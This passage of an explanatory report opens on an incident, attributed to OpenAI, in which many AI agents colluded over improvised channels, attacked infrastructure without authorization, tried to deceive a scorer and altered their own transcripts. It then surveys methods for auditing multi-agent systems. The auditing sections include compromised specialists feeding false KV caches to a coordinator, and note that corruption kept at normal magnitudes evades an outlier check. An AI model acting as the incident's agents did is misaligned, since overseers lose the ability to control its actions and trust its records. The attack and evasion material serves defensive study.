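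The agents also seem to have been inclined to help one another. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of the behavior Rogers's model predicts, in which individuals leave the work of searching to others. Agents shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks and took on jobs without much deliberation. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, and believes the agents were generalizing from that training when they began to improvise unauthorized ways to communicate.

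Only 21 of the 100 agents that joined the attack gave helping peers as a reason, so a disposition to help peers probably matters more for the sharing than for the attack. An experiment could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time, such as giving agents solvable tasks, removing the common channel, or using a model not trained in teamwork. In one related test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for customers could cut the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The test measured attacks rather than sharing, but it shows that the setting strongly affects what a model does.

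It is unclear whether sharing made the agents more successful at their tasks. OpenAI reports that the effort to deceive the scorer did not improve the evaluation score. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached technical milestones that a single long-running agent probably could not have, but they did not compare it with a group of isolated agents given the same total budget.

### A warning or an unusual accident?

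OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot" and, in its technical report, the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization. Alarmingly, agents with different tasks found one another, adopted common goals and kept going when they knew they had exceeded their instructions. Larsen, who co-wrote the wiki report and *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of AI development, told Axios, "We undersold how misaligned AIs would be this early."

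A less alarming reading is that the agents were cheating on tests, as AI systems have done for years, and that unusual conditions let them do it together. OpenAI's technical report attributes the misaligned behavior to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses for customers. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents took part. They duplicated work and spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mostly tried to deceive automated checks and very rarely tried to deceive people. On the wiki, agents seem to have behaved much like students passing notes in a timed exam, and only three of the thousands of posts described the group as a "swarm".

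The unusual conditions are a good explanation for the size of the July board and for the attack, but not for the sharing itself, because agents had already exchanged notes during training in May, and those on the wiki shared answers in a different kind of task. The behavior may not be limited to one company's models. According to the law firm Steptoe, agents in separate test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute, most of which used Anthropic's Mythos 5, also left instructions and files for later agents on a public site.

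## Can an auditor tell which model caused an outcome?

With complete logs, an auditor can usually tell which model wrote a word or a message, but often cannot tell which model caused the outcome. On the standard set of failed agent runs, the best published method finds the decisive step in half of the short runs and a third of the long ones. Internal states are harder to audit than text because an auditor cannot read them, though it may be possible to check that they arrived unchanged.

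### Who wrote a token?

When a router or a random draw picks one model for each token, the program can log the choice, so every token has a known author. If the program averages the models' probabilities, there is no author to log. An auditor can only work out how much of the chosen token's probability came from each model. With weights $\lambda_i$ and probabilities $p_i(x)$, model $i$'s share of token $x$ is

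$$\text{share}_i(x) = \frac{\lambda_i \, p_i(x)}{\sum_j \lambda_j \, p_j(x)}$$

Suppose two equally weighted models gave the chosen token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The first model's share is 0.5/1.1, or 45%. If the program had instead picked one of the two models at random and sampled this token from it, the probability that it had picked the first model would be 45%.

A model's share of a token's probability doesn't measure whether the model caused the token. If the token was both models' first choice, greedy search would have picked it from either one alone, so removing either model wouldn't have changed the token. In the example with medicines A and B, the general model's share of "stop" is 30% and the medical model's is 70%, but only the medical model would have written "stop" on its own. To find the cause, an auditor has to recompute the important tokens with one model left out.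 This also works for proxy tuning, where shares make no sense because the method multiplies and divides probabilities instead of adding them.

The share of tokens that a log shows a model proposed can differ from that model's share of the authorship. In the earlier example of CoS, which checks one model's proposals against the average, model B proposed 90% of the tokens in the text, but its share of the authorship over many tokens was 50% because the two models had equal weights.

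Even a correct record of which model wrote each word can mislead an auditor about which model caused the outcome. One model may write nearly all of an answer, but its text may only justify one word, such as "stop", that another model chose. The router also contributes to the outcome by assigning that word to the other model.

### Why testing each model is not enough

Two models that seem safe when tested separately can be unsafe together. In an invented example, the text so far is "The patient should", and doubling the dose would be dangerous.

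| | "continue" | "double" | "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With greedy search, model 1 writes "continue" and model 2 writes "stop". Neither recommends doubling the dose, but their average does.

If the program samples, averaging can't make a token more likely than it is under the model that gives it the highest probability. But the models' weaknesses can combine over several tokens. Suppose model 1 starts 10% of its answers with a false assumption and always corrects it later. Model 2 starts only 0.1% of its answers this way but never corrects the assumption. Alone, model 1 is never wrong and model 2 is wrong 0.1% of the time. If a router has model 1 write the openings and model 2 write the rest, 10% of the answers are wrong.

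Combined models can also perform worse in practice than the individual models, as Yun and colleagues found when they combined two models at every token. The combined system therefore needs its own test, and the result applies only to the versions tested. A team with five roles and three possible models for each has 243 possible line-ups to test.

### Which step was decisive?

When agents exchange messages, the log identifies the author of each one, and the auditor has to find the step that made the system fail. This is failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error by asking what would have happened otherwise. Take a failed run $\tau$, correct the action at step $t$, leave the earlier steps alone and let the later ones follow from the correction. If $Z$ is 1 for failure and 0 for success, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is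 the corrected run, the decisive step is

$$t^* = \min\{\, t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0 \,\}$$

It is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. In the following invented run, the right answer was that the patient should stop taking medicine A.

| Step | Agent | What it did | Would a correction have saved the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader | Looked up a medicine with a name similar to B's and reported no interaction | Yes |
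| 2 | Checker | Approved the report without comparing the names, which was its job | Yes, it would have sent the report back |
| 3 | Writer | Recommended that the patient continue | No, because the report gave it no reason to doubt |

Two steps qualify, and under the rule the reader agent is at fault because its error came first. Whether the writer agent's step qualifies depends on what counts as a correction. If an investigator could simply replace the writer's sentence with the right answer, the last step of almost any failed run would qualify, so someone has to judge what each agent could have known.

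In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) would blame the checker instead. They look for the earliest point when failure became inevitable, and they treat a run as recoverable while an agent responsible for catching the error has yet to act. Both rules are reasonable, but applying them to the same log puts the blame on different agents, so an auditor has to choose one first.

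When no single correction would fix a failure, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, blame the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one real log, three agents had to find the missing character in a short program. At step 8, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language's operators. The coordinator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and at step 12 an assistant made up a solution based on them. Wang and colleagues judge that correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped but not fixed the answer, so they blame step 12.

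Chance makes all these definitions harder to apply. If a system solves a task in 60% of attempts, a rerun after correcting a harmless step will also succeed 60% of the time, and one success could make that step look decisive. A fair test would rerun the system many times both with and without the correction.

### How often automatic methods find the step

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. A program assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single task. People designed the remaining one, a team of agents called Magentic-One. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the decisive errors, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these cases by discussion.

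The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the decisive error in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half it judged to contain the error. The table averages the results over both types of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
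| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5 | 13.6 |
| One step at a time | 32.1 | 14.2 |

The abstract attributes 53.5% and 14.2% to "the best method", but the two figures come from different methods. The better score for steps is only 2.6 points above guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

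The methods are more useful for narrowing down a search. On the Magentic-One logs, reading everything at once came within five steps of the decisive error 43% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. This is enough for a developer to decide which agent to improve, but not to determine what went wrong in a particular case.

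### What fuller logs add

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read. Chen and colleagues estimate that the missing input makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures recorded with each agent's full input, its tool results, and metadata such as the agents' set-up and the system's design. One of the three systems they recorded has a single agent, so they attributed its failures to components such as the planner.

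They then removed parts of the logs to see how much each part helped. These results are for a program that searches the log step by step and has the correct answer to the task.

| Contents of the log | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54 | 17 |
| Outputs and metadata | 56 | 19 |
| Outputs and inputs | 57 | 23 |
| Everything | 66 | 30 |

The abstract's improvement of "up to 76%" is the relative increase from 17% to 30%. Inputs helped more than metadata, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because an agent's input is easier to judge when the auditor also knows the agent's job. An auditor with the full logs but not the correct answer found the right step 26% of the time.

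Chen and colleagues also let the program rerun the system from a suspected step. This raised the score for steps to 33%, or six more correct steps among the 220 failures. That gain is so small that it could be due to chance.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. The program found 52% of decisive errors in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third, where most of that system's failures began. A bad plan may look reasonable until a later step fails because of it.

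### Tracing how an error spreads

Two methods from 2026 look for the origin of an error by reconstructing which steps used information from earlier ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, EMFA. It starts where the failure became visible and traces the information back, then goes forward again and labels where an error appeared, spread or was corrected. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a model judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

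DCFA, by Wang and colleagues, builds a similar map, makes a first guess at which step caused the outcome, and then examines the steps connected to it. For each of these steps, a model estimates how the outcome would change if the run were correct up to that point.

The table shows how often each method found the decisive step in Who&When. The short logs come from the automatically assembled teams and the long ones from Magentic-One.

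| Method | Model that did the analysis | Correct answer supplied | Short logs (%) | Long logs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | No | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| One step at a time | GPT-4o | No | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| DCFA | Average of six models | Yes | 44.8 | 20.7 |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | No | 50.0 | 32.8 |

Both methods are far better than the 2025 methods. EMFA scored higher than DCFA's average, even without being given the correct answer. With its best model for each type of log, DCFA reached 53.2% and 24.1%. The papers used different models, so these results don't show which method is better.

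EMFA beats the previous best method on the long logs by 3.4 points, or two logs out of 58. Its accuracy on short logs fell to about 40% when Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with any of three newer open models, so its prompts may be fitted to GPT-4o. EMFA also uses fixed rules for recurring questions of responsibility, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out. If those rules reflect the habits of Who&When's three annotators, the method may do worse on logs labelled by other people.

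Experts disagree, which also limits how well any method can score. In Chen and colleagues' first round of labelling, agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Wang and colleagues warn against using their method to assign accountability automatically and recommend it only as an aid to human analysis.

### Failures that belong to no single agent

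Naming an agent doesn't explain what kind of failure occurred. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sort failures into 14 types in three groups:

- **System design:** for example, an agent ignores its role, repeats a finished step or doesn't know when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents:** an agent withholds information, ignores another's message or fails to ask about an unclear request.
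- **Checking:** the system stops too early, or an agent approves a wrong result or checks only part of it.

In the run with the reader and the checker, the checker's mistake belongs in the last group. But if the designer never told the checker to compare names, the fault lies in the design, and replacing the checker with a better model might not help. Failure attribution always returns an agent and a step, so it can make a missing instruction look like an agent's error. An auditor therefore needs to know the type of failure as well as the decisive step.

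### False contributions in a cache

When agents pass KV caches, a log of their messages is no longer enough to tell which model caused an outcome. *When Latent Agents Lie* tested teams in which several specialists each held part of the evidence for a decision. Each sent a coordinator a short written statement and its full cache. The experimenters then compromised one specialist in each team. On 65 problems with Qwen3-4B, the coordinator answered 32% correctly when all specialists were honest.

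When one specialist argued for a wrong answer, the coordinator picked that answer in 27 of the 65 cases. Accuracy fell to 23%, a drop that is within the range of chance. Corrupting the numbers in a specialist's cache did much more damage. Two crude forms of corruption reduced accuracy to zero, although the specialist's written statement could still look plausible.

The paper also reports results for teams whose specialists communicated only in text, but these don't show that text is safer. With a compromised specialist, the text teams scored 28% to 32%, more than the 23% they scored when no specialist was compromised. The attack is unlikely to have raised the scores, so the comparison is too noisy or too loosely matched to measure how well text communication resists false contributions.

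A verifier that read only the written statements did barely better than chance. It rejected 33 of the 65 statements from specialists arguing for a wrong answer, but also 89 of the 188 honest ones. When the caches were corrupt, accuracy with this verifier was only about 15%. A check for unusually large numbers in the cache caught all the crude corruption, but none of the corruption designed to keep the numbers at a normal size.

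### What a signature or a hidden mark can detect

The paper's most reliable defense was a signature. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the cache, its own identity, the task and its written statement. The receiver recomputes the code and rejects the cache if the two codes don't match. In a replay of recorded runs, this check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. Most of the replay used descriptions of the caches instead of their full contents, but separate tests confirmed that changing a single number invalidates the code. A signature can't detect a false cache that the sender itself produced and signed.

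*KVMARK* puts the evidence inside the cache. The sender adds a faint pattern to some of the cache's numbers, and a program with the secret key measures the pattern's strength. Genuine caches scored about 0.31, and the program accepts anything above 0.01. In 1,500 handoffs, no cache checked with the wrong key scored above 0.007. The key can also depend on the question, so that an old cache resent for a new question should fail, and only 1 of 500 such caches passed.

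The mark can also reveal when an agent has ignored its input. Each agent adds to the cache it receives, so earlier agents' marks should still be present at the end. When an agent in the middle ignored its input and made something up, the earlier marks passed the check in at most 5 of 500 runs.

The mark is much weaker at detecting alterations, for which a signature is the better tool. The paper reports 100% detection under every attack it tested, but "detection" there means that the program still found the mark, so the altered caches would pass as genuine by the paper's own rule. One alteration reduced the team's accuracy from 92.4% to 1.4% but lowered the score only from 0.307 to 0.302, which is less than the normal variation between handoffs. The paper identified which layers had changed by comparing 500 caches before and after an alteration, but an auditor would seldom have the unaltered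 copies.

### An intact message may still be unreadable

A valid signature proves that a cache arrived as the sender produced it, but an auditor also wants to know what information the cache gave the receiver and whether it was true, which a signature cannot show. A correctly signed cache may hardly reflect an important line in a patient's record, and nobody could see that. If the sender signed a text summary instead, a doctor could compare it with the record.

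An auditor can still measure a cache's influence without understanding it. *When Latent Agents Lie* removed one specialist at a time and asked the coordinator again. Of 21 correct answers, 10 became wrong without one particular specialist. Testing every combination of four specialists takes 15 runs. These tests can show which specialist's cache mattered, but not which fact in it affected the answer.

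### What an audit record would hold

A useful record depends on what passes between the models.

| What passes | What to record | What an auditor can then find out |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | The model and version behind each token, and the router's score | Who wrote each token and how close the router's decision was |
| Next-token probabilities | The weights, and each model's probabilities for the chosen token and a few alternatives | Each model's share and what it would have written alone |
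| Messages | Every agent's full input and output, tool results, prompts and roles | Which step was probably decisive |
| Caches | The sender's input, a signature and, where possible, the cache | Whether it changed on the way and how much it mattered |

The operator also has to keep the sampling settings and a copy of the agents' environment for reruns. The operator should store the record where the agents can't write to it, since some of the agents in OpenAI's July incident altered their own transcripts.

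Recording token probabilities can take little storage. For a 200-token answer, the full distributions of two models over a vocabulary of 131,000 entries take up about 105 MB at 2 bytes per entry, but the chosen token and five alternatives from each model take up only about 12 KB. An operator that keeps the text and the exact model versions can also recompute the probabilities later.

Caches take far more storage. *When Latent Agents Lie* reports transferring about 279 MB per question, so a system that answers 1,000 questions a day would have to store 279 GB daily. KVMARK's pattern also adds computing time. Adding and checking it took 378 milliseconds for a cache of only 14 tokens, and the time grows in proportion to length, according to the paper. At that rate, a cache of 1,000 tokens would need about 27 seconds, which could cancel out the time saved by not writing text. The paper says better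 code should make the process much faster.

DCFA took about 300 seconds to analyze each log, compared with 15 seconds for a single reading by a model. Full logs contain whatever private information the agents read, so the operator has to protect them and decide how long to keep them.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to record events automatically, and their providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Providers must also document the system's design, including how its software components feed into one another. However, the Act does not explicitly require the logs to identify which of several models produced a particular step or token.
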